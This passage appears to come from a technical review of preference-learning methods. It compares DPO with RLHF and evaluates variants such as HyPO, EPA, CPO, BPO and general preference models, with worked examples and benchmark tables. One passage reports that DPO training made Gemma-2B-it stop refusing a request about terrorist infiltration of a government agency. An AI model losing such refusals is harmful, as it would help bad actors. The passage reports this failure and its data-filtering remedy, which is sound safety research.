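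Limited data can favour RLHF even when both networks could express the right answer. Consider responses of two tokens, y and then ω, with reward u(y) + v(y,ω). A reward model can learn the two parts separately. A policy has to choose y before ω, so its probability for y must also reflect what is likely to follow. Up to a constant, DPO has to learn this implicit reward for the first token:

u(y) + β log Σ_ω π_ref(ω|y) exp(v(y,ω)/β).

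Suppose each first token has d features and only k of them affect u(y). The second term can depend on all d, so the policy may have to learn a complicated function where the reward model learns a simple one. The paper constructs a task in which the reward model's error is at most about √(k log d / n) after n comparisons, while DPO's is at least about d/n. With 10,000 features, 10 of them relevant, and 100,000 comparisons, the bounds are 0.03 and 0.1, ignoring constants. The reward model's bound falls more slowly as n grows, so it exceeds DPO's beyond about 1.1 million comparisons. A method that is harder to compute reduces the reward model's error to about k log d / n, which is smaller than DPO's bound at any n.

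The proof covers a specially designed task and assumes that the parameters for the second token are already known. In the GPT-2 experiments, which used 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. *Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also finds that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective than to fit an explicit reward. The paper separately suggests that DPO generalises less well because it trains a model to write good answers, which is harder than telling good answers from bad ones.

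### Responses missing from the data

In the one-parameter example, every pair appears at least occasionally, but in real datasets nearly all possible responses never appear in a comparison. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) examines how much of the response space the data must cover if the reference policy generates the pairs.

Global coverage requires a constant C such that no policy in the class makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. If policies are unrestricted, one can put all its probability on any single response, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. Local coverage requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference.

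If the learned reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a multiple of C√ε. C is the global constant for DPO, but for RLHF it is the local constant, which is never larger and can be much smaller. Local coverage still requires covering more than the best policy, and Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the best policy isn't enough for ordinary RLHF.

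RLHF needs only local coverage because it computes its KL penalty on the policy's own responses. If the reward model's outputs lie between −R and R, moving away from the reference policy can raise the average reward by at most 2R. The penalty would exceed this gain if the KL divergence were above 2R/β, so the final policy must stay within that limit.

However, this limit can be very loose. With R = 5 and β = 0.1, it is 100 nats. A policy that always gives one particular response is within that distance if the response has a reference probability of at least e^(−100), so the local constant can be as large as e^100. With the same R and β = 1, it can be as large as e^10, or about 22,000. The theorem identifies a real difference between the methods, but its worst-case guarantee for RLHF may have little practical value at the small values of β that developers often use with DPO.

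Song and colleagues show how DPO can fail when the reference policy never produces C, one of three possible responses. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each, their true rewards are equal, and β = 0.1. If DPO's implicit rewards for A and B are both too low by 0.01, their probabilities add up to only 90.5% and C gets the other 9.5%. The gap between A and B is still correct, so the DPO loss doesn't change. But the KL divergence is infinite because C's reference probability is zero. The same can happen with IPO. In a real language model, C would have a tiny reference probability, so the divergence would be large but finite.

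Their remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels, so HyPO doesn't require a reward model. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, it had the following effect.

| Model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, HyPO | KL divergence, DPO | KL divergence, HyPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
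| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Llama 3 8B Instruct also did better with HyPO than with DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, with a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% compared with 28.4%. On MT-Bench, DPO lowered the original model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. These results support the claim that DPO's control of the KL divergence is too weak. HyPO still did worse than RLHF on the summaries, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better.

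### How shared parameters can help

The restrictions that cause misspecification can also let DPO infer comparisons missing from the data. Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses, A, B and C, where B's features are exactly halfway between those of A and C. If the reward is linear in the features and B's reward is 4.5 higher than A's, C's must be 4.5 higher than B's. DPO can then learn that C is best from comparisons of A and B alone. (The published example swaps the two reward weights, which would make C the worst.) The policy in Gopalan and colleagues' example also forces two reward gaps to be equal, but the true gaps differ.

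Song and colleagues simulated 100 responses described by 16 features and trained on comparisons among only 50 of them. DPO and reinforcement learning both raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. When each response instead had its own independent parameter, DPO raised the average probability of unseen responses without any information about their quality. So whether missing responses harm a real language model depends on how well it generalises from the responses people compared.

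### When the DPO loss has several minimisers

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that DPO may miss the RLHF solution because its loss can have more than one minimiser. They prove that the loss has more than one minimiser whenever some response never appears in a comparison. Given one minimiser, we can get another by multiplying the probabilities of all the other responses by the same factor and giving the remaining probability to the unseen response. This doesn't change the ratios between compared responses, so the loss stays the same. In Song and colleagues' three-response example, this change left A and B with 90.5% of the probability between them and gave C the other 9.5%.

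Whether the loss has a unique minimiser depends on which pairs can occur and on what the policy can express. If the policy is unrestricted but the responses split into two groups that are never compared with each other, there are several minimisers, because the probability of one whole group can rise relative to the other without changing the loss. If the policy is also unrestricted but a chain of comparisons links every response to every other, and the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the minimiser is unique. It has to match the preference probability of each compared pair, which fixes all the reward gaps, and only one policy with those gaps has probabilities that add up to 1.

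With unlimited data, a reference policy meets this condition if it gives every response some probability and draws the two responses in each pair independently. No finite dataset meets it, because most possible responses don't appear. There may still be only one solution, because a language model shares parameters between responses, as in Song and colleagues' example, but that solution isn't guaranteed to be the right one.

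### The energy-based alternative

Hong and colleagues replace the Bradley–Terry model with one that compares each response with all others at once. They define p(y|x) as the probability that y is preferred to every other possible response, and assume that

p(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(x,y′)).

This is an energy-based model, in which each outcome's probability is proportional to the exponential of minus its energy. The energy here is minus the reward. Training replaces the reward r with the implicit reward to obtain a distribution q, and maximises the likelihood under q of responses drawn from p. The loss is a constant plus the KL divergence of p from q, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the RLHF optimum is the only policy that minimises the loss.

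This model still assumes one score per response, because it applies Luce's choice rule to the set of all responses. The guarantee of uniqueness also requires more information, because p must be known for every response. If C never appears in the data, the Bradley–Terry likelihood leaves its reward undetermined, while the energy-based likelihood treats C as a response that nobody would rank first. Hong and colleagues assume that only finitely many responses could ever be ranked first and that all others have a reward of minus infinity.

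The sum over all responses is impossible to compute, so they approximate it with a loss called energy preference alignment (EPA):

−log [ exp(r̂(x,y_w)) / ( exp(r̂(x,y_w)) + Σ exp(r̂(x,y′)) ) ].

The denominator sums over "strong negatives", which are rejected responses to the same prompt, and "weak negatives", which are responses to other prompts in the batch. With one strong negative and no weak ones, the loss is the same as DPO's. The weak negatives need no labels, because a response to a different prompt is almost certainly worse. They help keep the policy from moving probability to irrelevant text, but they provide little information about a plausible response that nobody has compared.

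Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01.

| Training | Strong negatives | Weak negatives | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| Weak negatives only | 0 | 2 | 9.4% | 6.57 |
| EPA | 1 | 1 | 21.1% | 7.29 |
| EPA | 1 | 2 | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| EPA | 1 | 6 | 16.6% | 7.57 |
| Strong negatives only | 3 | 0 | 17.3% | 7.50 |
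| EPA | 3 | 2 | 22.0% | 7.58 |
| EPA | 3 | 8 | 24.5% | 7.19 |

EPA usually beat DPO on at least one of the two tests, but the best number of negatives often differed between them. In theory, the approximation error disappears as the number of negatives grows, if the negatives are generated in a particular way. Responses taken from other prompts aren't guaranteed to meet that condition. With one strong negative, increasing the number of weak negatives from one to six lowered the AlpacaEval score.

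Other results make it hard to attribute the gain to a unique minimiser. Adding a constant margin to the DPO loss raised DPO's scores to 22.3% on AlpacaEval and 7.67 on MT-Bench, close to EPA's 23.0% and 7.68 with the same margin. Hong and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its MT-Bench score, which tends to inflate results on that test. EPA needs more computation and memory than DPO, which they call a major handicap.

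Their most direct evidence on missing comparisons comes from the implicit rewards of a model trained with DPO. Answers to unrelated prompts should have had far lower implicit rewards than rejected answers to the right prompt, but the rewards were not much lower.

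## Does fitting the preferences make the preferred response more likely?

The DPO loss falls whenever the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured from the reference policy. A falling loss therefore does not imply that the preferred response is now more probable than the rejected one, or that it is more probable than it was before training.

Suppose the reference policy produces the rejected response y_l 10% of the time and the preferred response y_w 0.1% of the time, a ratio of 100 to 1. The true reward of y_w is higher by 2, and β = 1. The best policy multiplies the odds in favour of y_w by e², or about 7.4, so y_l is still about 13.5 times as likely as y_w. Whether the probability of y_w itself rises or falls depends on how good all the other responses are.

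| Policy | Preferred (reward 2) | Rejected (reward 0) | All other responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.10% | 10% | 89.9% |
| Optimum if the others have reward 0 | 0.73% | 9.9% | 89.3% |
| Optimum if the others have reward 3 | 0.04% | 0.55% | 99.4% |

Both optimal policies predict the 88% preference exactly. In the last row, y_w has lost more than half its probability. This is the right result because y_w was only the better of two poor responses.

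A smaller β can make y_w the more probable response. In this example, that happens once β is below about 0.43. At β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of y_w over the other response by e²⁰, to almost 5 million to 1.

### How often policies rank the pair correctly

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a policy gives the preferred response at least as much probability as the rejected one. Most of the preference-trained models they tested, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO, scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Random guessing would score 50%.

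They compared these scores with those of a policy that had optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. They calculated the ideal scores from the reference policy and the share of raters who preferred each response. On the AlpacaFarm validation data, the four models they tested ranked 40–42% of pairs correctly, while the ideal policies would have ranked 93–99% correctly at the median of the β values tried.

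Preferred responses are often longer, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. This helps explain how trained models could do worse than guessing. Dividing each log-probability by the length raised the models' scores to 53–54%, compared with ideal medians of 73–98%. The ideal figures are probably too high, because the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty even when few people voted.

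Chen and colleagues also tracked a sample of 1,000 training pairs from HH-RLHF while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. By the time the validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model ranked wrongly at the start. The loss had fallen mainly because the model widened the gap on pairs it already ranked correctly.

A short theorem explains why corrections are rare. Let c be the log of the reference policy's odds in favour of the rejected response. The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when its DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With odds of 100 to 1 and β = 1, the loss has to fall from 0.69 at the start of training to 0.01, which means predicting a 99% probability that the preferred response wins. At β = 0.1, a loss of 0.49 is enough. But c is a sum over all the tokens in both responses, so it can be far larger than log 100,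 and the pairs that were hardest to correct were much longer than those that were easy to correct.

It is less clear that a high ranking accuracy is desirable. A policy will almost never produce either of two particular long texts, so which one it ranks higher has little direct effect on what it writes. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and win rate (how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses) both rose early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

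These results come from models released in 2023 and early 2024. Two years later, Wills and colleagues treat the gap between relative gains and actual rankings as a property of the DPO objective. They add that a policy could shift every pair in the preferred direction without producing better responses.

### Does DPO's equivalence to RLHF depend on the ranking?

Yang and colleagues see a more serious fault. Their main theorem states that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the RLHF optimum gives the preferred response the higher probability in every pair in the data. In terms of the reference policy, the condition is

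log(π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) > −(reward gap)/β.

The example above violates it at β = 1, because the left side is −4.6 and the right side is −2.

DPO's derivation substitutes the optimal policy into the Bradley–Terry model, which is valid whether or not that policy favours y_w. In the main text of their paper, they say that the derivation needs the policy to favour y_w, but they concede in an appendix that the substitution holds either way. In the example, the log-odds in favour of y_w are −4.6 under the reference policy and −2.6 under the optimal one. The difference is 2, and σ(2) gives the correct 88%.

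The theorem therefore rests on a separate proof that DPO and RLHF have different optima when the condition fails. The proof starts from the RLHF optimum, moves some probability from y_l to y_w, and concludes that the DPO loss falls. But it calculates the loss as if y_w won every comparison. If 88% of annotators prefer y_w, the loss rises on the 12% of labels that favour y_l. For example, if the change widens the implicit reward gap from 2 to 3, the loss on the labels favouring y_w falls from 0.127 to 0.049, but the average loss over all labels rises from 0.365 to 0.406, so the RLHF optimum was also the DPO optimum.

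The proof also never uses the fact that the condition is violated. If every label for a pair prefers the same response, the same step would lower the loss on that pair even when the reference policy already ranks it correctly. This contradicts the other half of the theorem, which says that the RLHF optimum minimises the DPO loss whenever the condition holds. The argument establishes only the known problem that DPO has no finite optimum with such labels, regardless of which response the reference policy favours.

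Yang and colleagues also argue that the gradient becomes too weak to correct a bad ranking. DPO's gradient weight does shrink as the implicit reward gap grows. In the 100-to-1 example at β = 1, it falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.01 when the two responses become equally probable. At β = 0.1, it is still 0.39 at that point. But if the labels reflect a true reward gap of 2, the weaker gradient is not what prevents the ranking from changing at β = 1. The gradients from labels favouring each response cancel out before the ranking changes, as they should.

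They measured how common such pairs are in a preference dataset based on UltraFeedback, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. By their count, 45.5% of pairs violate the condition. The reference policy's log-odds had a standard deviation of 47, whereas the shift due to reward averaged only 0.2. That average implies a typical reward gap of 0.02, or a preference of 50.5%, so the rewards were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. A 73% preference would shift the log-odds by 10, which is still small compared with 47. Even with correctly scaled rewards, then, an ideal policy would make the dispreferred response more likely than the preferred one in many pairs.

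### Adding a margin to the loss

Yang and colleagues' remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards the policy for favouring the preferred responses:

γ × average over the pairs of log(π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)).

Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero, and replacing the unknown optimal probabilities with the reference policy's, leads to the loss

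−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) − m ), where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin m trains the policy towards a larger implicit reward gap than the preference implies. In the 100-to-1 example at β = 1, any margin above 2.6 makes y_w the more probable response. The implicit reward gap then corresponds to at least 99% of people preferring y_w, although only 88% do. Lowering β to 0.4 would also reverse the ranking, and the gap would still match the 88% preference.

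The derivation has two problems. The new objective has no maximum, because pushing the probability of y_l towards zero makes the added term grow without limit while the KL penalty stays finite. The margin m is also unusable as written for responses of ordinary length. With the γ of 0.25 used in the experiments, a response with a reference probability of e^(−100) gives an m of about 10⁴². Every pair would then keep a gradient weight of 1 throughout training, whatever the policy learned.

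One appendix recommends this full margin, while another calls a single constant margin the most practical form. The results fit a moderate margin better. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were about 26% for γ of 0.10 and 0.15 and 31–34% for γ between 0.20 and 0.40, whereas such changes in γ would have made no difference with margins of 10⁴².

The main comparison trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested it on two sets of chat prompts.

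| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO (no reference policy) | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's advantage over DPO is small on AlpacaEval and clearer on Arena-Hard, where the 90% confidence intervals of the two methods do not overlap.

Yang and colleagues then deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. Starting from these worsened models, DPO reached length-controlled win rates of 15–17% and CPO reached 24–28%. They also tracked the pairs on which the policy had improved but still favoured the rejected response. The number of these pairs fell quickly under CPO, while many remained under DPO.

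A margin therefore seems to help when the starting model is poor, but another of their tests casts doubt on the explanation. They replaced the reference policy's log-odds with zero wherever these favoured the rejected response, so that the loss no longer started from a negative target. Although this removed the supposed cause of the problem, the win rate was only 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO under the same judge. Much of CPO's benefit probably comes from pushing harder on all pairs.

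A second version of the method, E-CPOC, requires the log-odds in favour of y_w to exceed a fixed minimum. The true reward gap is unknown, so the loss is set for the worst case, a gap of zero, and its target is higher than the constraint requires. In the 100-to-1 example with a minimum of 0.1, the constraint alone would make y_w 1.1 times as probable as y_l, but the loss has a target of about 8 times. Yang and colleagues did not test this version.

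### Why both probabilities can fall

During DPO training, the preferred response often becomes less probable than it was at the start, while the probability of the rejected response falls even further. Researchers call this likelihood displacement. *ACPO* (2026) shows a typical pattern in a model that handles images and text, where the implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly, then declined along with that of the rejected response.

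The loss allows the preferred response y_w to become less likely because it depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of y_w and the rejected response y_l. If every response had its own separate parameter, a training step on a single pair would always make y_w more likely and y_l less likely. In a real language model the two responses share parameters, so a step meant to raise the probability of y_w can lower it instead.

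Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters along g_w − g_l. Up to the size of the step, the changes are

change in log π(y_w|x) = g_w·g_w − g_w·g_l,
change in log π(y_l|x) = g_w·g_l − g_l·g_l.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1). The log-probability of y_w then changes by 1 − 2 = −1 and that of y_l by 2 − 5 = −3. The gap widens by 2, which lowers the loss, but both responses become less likely. This happens when the gradients point in similar directions and the gradient for y_l is longer.

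Similar texts tend to have similar gradients, which fits the finding in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) that displacement is worst when the two responses in a pair resemble each other. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls this sharing between similar texts "semantic spillover". In its tests of single training steps, training on a pair hardly changed the probabilities of unrelated responses, and the paper suggests that spillover between related responses may cause displacement.

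Some of the fall in likelihood would occur even under the best policy. If responses are sampled from the reference policy, their average log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), equals minus the KL divergence of π_ref from π, so it is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference. Preferred responses can therefore gain log-probability on average only if rejected ones lose more.

In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a uniform reference policy, suppose annotators compare each pair equally often. At the exact optimum for β = 1, the preferred response's log-probability is on average 0.10 higher than under the reference policy, and the rejected response's is 0.72 lower. At β = 0.5, even the preferred response's log-probability is on average 0.23 lower. Probability has moved to the best response from the other two, including the middle one, which wins most of its comparisons with the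 worst. A declining curve for preferred responses, such as the one in *ACPO*, is therefore not enough to show that training has gone wrong.

The harm depends on where the probability goes. *Unintentional Unalignment* documents cases in which it moved to responses with the opposite meaning. In one of these cases, recounted in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), Gemma-2B-it at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency. DPO training then shifted probability away from refusals and could make the model comply, which no optimal policy for a sensible reward would do.

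Filtering the data can prevent such failures. *Unintentional Unalignment* introduces a score, CHES, that measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Removing the pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores stopped the model from losing its refusals, which is good evidence that similar pairs caused the problem. Other researchers change the training objective, as in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), which replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance from the reference policy.

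### Balanced preference optimisation

A more direct remedy is to stop a fall in the rejected response from making up for a fall in the preferred one. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BPO*, write r_w and r_l for the implicit rewards of the two responses and replace DPO's gap, r_w − r_l, with

min(r_w, −α r_l), where α is between 0 and 1.

Suppose r_w = −1 and r_l = −4, so both responses have lost probability. The gap is 3, so the DPO loss is only 0.05 and further training on this pair would barely change the model. With α = 1, balanced preference optimisation (BPO) uses the smaller of −1 and 4 instead of the gap. Its loss is 1.31, and the only way to reduce it is to make the preferred response more likely.

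With the logistic loss, the gradient for a pair has two cases:

- if r_w < −α r_l, it is −β σ(−r_w) ∇log π(y_w|x), so the step raises the preferred response;
- otherwise, it is αβ σ(α r_l) ∇log π(y_l|x), so the step lowers the rejected response.

Training alternates between the two and keeps r_w close to −α r_l. Sun and colleagues describe a smaller α as a lighter penalty on the rejected response, and it does make each downward step smaller. But at the balance point r_l = −r_w/α, so with α = 0.3 the log-probability of the rejected response has to fall more than three times as far as that of the preferred response rises.

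Their theorem states that if the balanced margin on a pair is at least γ, then π(y_w|x) ≥ exp(γ/β) π_ref(y_w|x). This follows from the definition, because if the minimum is at least γ, so is r_w. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches a positive margin, and sometimes no policy can reach one on every pair. If A is preferred to B in one pair and B to C in another, B has to become less probable to satisfy the first label and more probable to satisfy the second. DPO can satisfy both labels by placing B between A and C.

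BPO also drops the Bradley–Terry model behind DPO, and its loss is no longer the negative log-likelihood of a standard preference model. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats A add up to 1. If we read BPO's loss with α = 1 as a negative log-likelihood, these probabilities are σ(min(r_A, −r_B)) and σ(min(r_B, −r_A)). They add up to 1 only when r_A = −r_B, and to less than 1 otherwise. With r_A = 2 and r_B = 0, they are 50% and 12%, which leaves 38% assigned to neither outcome.

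For a single pair with many labels and α = 1, the BPO loss is lowest when r_A equals the log-odds that A is preferred and r_B equals minus that value. If A is preferred in 73% of the labels, the rewards are 1 and −1, so the gap between them is 2, compared with 1 under DPO. The policy's odds then change as much as they would under DPO with β halved. If the same response is preferred in every label, the best rewards are still infinite.

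### What the BPO experiments show

Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics problems. They sampled eight solutions to each problem and checked the final answers. They discarded problems on which all eight were right or all eight wrong, and for the rest they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one. The labels therefore record whether the final answer was correct, with no disagreement between annotators.

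With BPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.7% on five competition-level tests. The paper's headline gain of 11.7 points is over the untrained base model, which averaged 35.0%. DPO averaged 41.0%, 5.7 points below BPO. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. The base model solved seven of them, DPO two and BPO nine. The last column below averages the other four tests.

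| Training | Average of five tests | Average without AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (base model) | 35.0% | 37.9% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 49.6% |
| SLiC | 41.7% | 49.7% |
| IPO | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 43.6% | 49.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| DPOP | 44.9% | 50.3% |
| BPO | 46.7% | 50.8% |

Without AIME 2024, BPO leads DPO by 1.2 points and is slightly behind IPO.

The 46.7% also comes from combining the balanced margin with the hinge loss that SLiC uses, at α = 0.3. With DPO's own logistic loss and the same α, the balanced margin raised the average by 3.5 points, from 41.0% to 44.5%. It improved results for all six loss functions compared, by 0.4 to 5.0 points. The gains over DPO were larger for some other models, at 10.1 points for both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 6.0 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

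In the training curves, BPO worked as intended: the implicit reward of preferred responses stayed positive and kept rising, while it declined with the earlier methods. It is less clear that this is why accuracy improved, because raising the probability of correct solutions is close to what supervised fine-tuning does, and a supervised version of the same base model scored almost as well as BPO with the logistic loss. The tests also provide little evidence about human preferences, where the preferred response may be only the better of two poor ones and making it more likely could be a mistake.

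### DPOP and Cal-DPO

DPOP and Cal-DPO, both from 2024, tackle the same problem by adding terms to the DPO loss. As Sun and colleagues describe them, DPOP enforces a minimum probability for the preferred response, and Cal-DPO regularises the size of the implicit rewards. DPOP's term thus has no effect while the preferred response keeps its probability, whereas Cal-DPO's also affects pairs where that probability hasn't fallen. BPO is stricter than DPOP in one respect, because its loss keeps pushing the preferred response's probability above its original level.

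Sun and colleagues argue that such added constraints can bias training and make models generalise less well. Their own scores only weakly support this. DPOP scored 44.9%, slightly above the 44.5% for BPO with the logistic loss at α = 0.3, and Cal-DPO scored about one point below BPO. In their training curves, the implicit reward of the preferred responses also falls under the earlier variants, though DPOP is meant to prevent this. All these comparisons come from the team that proposed BPO, and differences of a point or less on tests this small could easily be chance.

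## Can preferences be modelled without a single score?

A general preference model takes a prompt and two responses, A and B, and predicts s(A,B), the log-odds that people prefer A to B, without scoring either response separately. Swapping the responses must reverse the sign, so s(A,B) = −s(B,A). The probabilities of the two outcomes then add up to 1, and a response ties with itself. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B), where r is the score of a single response. In general, s(A,B) + s(B,C) + s(C,A) needn't be zero, as it is under Bradley–Terry, so the model can fit a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

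The simplest design is a language model that reads both responses together and predicts the winner. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. The prediction can depend on which response comes first, even if developers shuffle the order during training. The computation also grows with the number of pairs. Comparing eight responses with each other takes 28 readings, or 56 if the model reads each pair in both orders, whereas a reward model reads each response once.

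### Responses as vectors

Zhang and colleagues propose a general preference model (GPM) that reads each response separately, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a number. If A has the vector (a₁, a₂) and B has (b₁, b₂), the log-odds are

s(A,B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

The formula rotates A's vector anticlockwise by 90 degrees and takes the inner product with B's. The result is the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B, so A beats B when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from A. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the result, a property called skew symmetry.

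If the second coordinate is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, and the first coordinate is a Bradley–Terry reward. A cycle requires vectors spread around the origin. For the two-thirds cycle, A, B and C can be vectors of equal length at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A two-thirds preference has log-odds of 0.693, and the sine of 120 degrees is 0.866, so the squared length must be 0.693/0.866 = 0.80. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

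Vectors with more coordinates can fit more complicated preferences, because the model applies the same formula to each pair of coordinates and adds up the results. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough coordinates can reproduce any set of log-odds among a finite number of responses. In their experiments, the vectors had two to eight coordinates and a fixed length of 1. A separate output, based only on the prompt, set the weight of each pair.

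On four datasets of artificial preference cycles, GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9% correctly. A ranking of three responses in a cycle can agree with at most two of the three comparisons, so a model that gives each response a single score could have reached 67%.

### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Two coordinates are not enough to represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all. The vectors in the cycle must surround the origin, but a fourth response can beat all three only if their vectors lie on one side of a line through the origin. Huang and colleagues show that four coordinates are enough, with two for the cycle and two for the winner. They also claim that, for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle leaves no room for a winner. Their proof doesn't establish this,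 because it takes a cycle that needs only two coordinates and copies it across the rest. The claim does hold for some cycles that use every coordinate.

Their hybrid reward-cyclic model (HRC) therefore adds an ordinary reward to a GPM:

s(A,B) = r(A) − r(B) + c(A,B), where c is the cyclic part.

Once the distribution of opponents is fixed, any set of log-odds splits into a reward and a cyclic part in exactly one way. The reward is a response's average log-odds against a random opponent, as in the squared-error fit behind triangle-curl, and the cyclic part is what remains after subtracting the differences in reward. Suppose A, B and C form the two-thirds cycle, and D beats each of them with log-odds of 2. Against an opponent drawn equally from all four, D averages 1.5 and the others average −0.5. The reward gap of 2 equals D's log-odds against each of the others, so the cyclic part contains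 only the cycle among A, B and C.

A trained model doesn't fully separate the two parts. The cyclic part contains no ranking only if the vectors average to zero. In one of Huang and colleagues' models the average was (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. The size of the cyclic part therefore doesn't reliably measure how cyclic the preferences are.

Another experiment tested HRC on a cycle with a winner, meaning three responses that beat one another in a circle and a fourth that beats them all. It used UltraFeedback, which rates four responses to each prompt on several criteria, and each comparison within the cycle was decided by a different criterion. HRC and a four-coordinate GPM both learned first that the fourth response wins, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. HRC learned the winner faster and finished with higher accuracy. A two-coordinate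 GPM never learned the cycle. These labels form a cycle only because the criterion changes from pair to pair, so the experiment tests what the models can represent, not what people prefer.

Results on ordinary preference tests are less impressive. The table gives each model's accuracy with its best number of coordinates. Zhang and colleagues ran the RewardBench tests, and Huang and colleagues trained their own models for RewardBench 2.

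| Test and base model | Bradley–Terry | GPM | HRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench, Gemma 2B | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
| RewardBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
| RewardBench 2, Gemma 2B | 55.9% | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| RewardBench 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 71.0% |

GPM's large gain with the small model on RewardBench almost disappears on RewardBench 2. HRC's lead there is about as large as the effect of minor design changes. For example, removing the constraint on vector length lowered the Llama version's accuracy by 1.0 point with two cyclic coordinates and raised it by 0.6 points with four.

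### What to aim for when no response is best

A general preference model can't simply replace the Bradley–Terry model inside DPO, because a policy has only one implicit reward per response. A general model also doesn't determine which responses the policy should produce. A response that a majority prefers to each alternative, called the Condorcet winner, is an obvious choice, but if the responses form a cycle, none of them is preferred to all the others.

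In a game where two players each submit a response and a random annotator picks between them, a von Neumann winner is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. One always exists, by John von Neumann's minimax theorem for games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats it as the natural goal when preferences can form cycles. Social choice theorists call the same distribution over responses a maximal lottery, an idea that Halpern and colleagues trace to Germain Kreweras and Peter Fishburn.

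In the two-thirds cycle, the von Neumann winner produces A, B and C a third of the time each. Against this mixture, A ties with itself, wins two thirds of the time against B and a third of the time against C, so it wins exactly half overall. The same is true of B and C, so no policy can beat the mixture more than half the time. Any other mixture loses to some policy more than half the time. For example, if a policy produces A half the time and B and C a quarter each, a policy that always answers C beats it 54% of the time.

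The shares are unequal when the majorities differ in size. Suppose 40% of people rank the responses A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. A formula in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) gives A a share of 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Each share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two responses, so C gets more than B even though fewer people rank C first.

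If there is a Condorcet winner, the von Neumann winner always produces it, however narrowly it beats the other responses. In the earlier example of summary lengths, it would always write medium summaries, even though they win only 50.3% of comparisons. Adding exact copies of a response doesn't affect the result, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-copies can, however similar they are.

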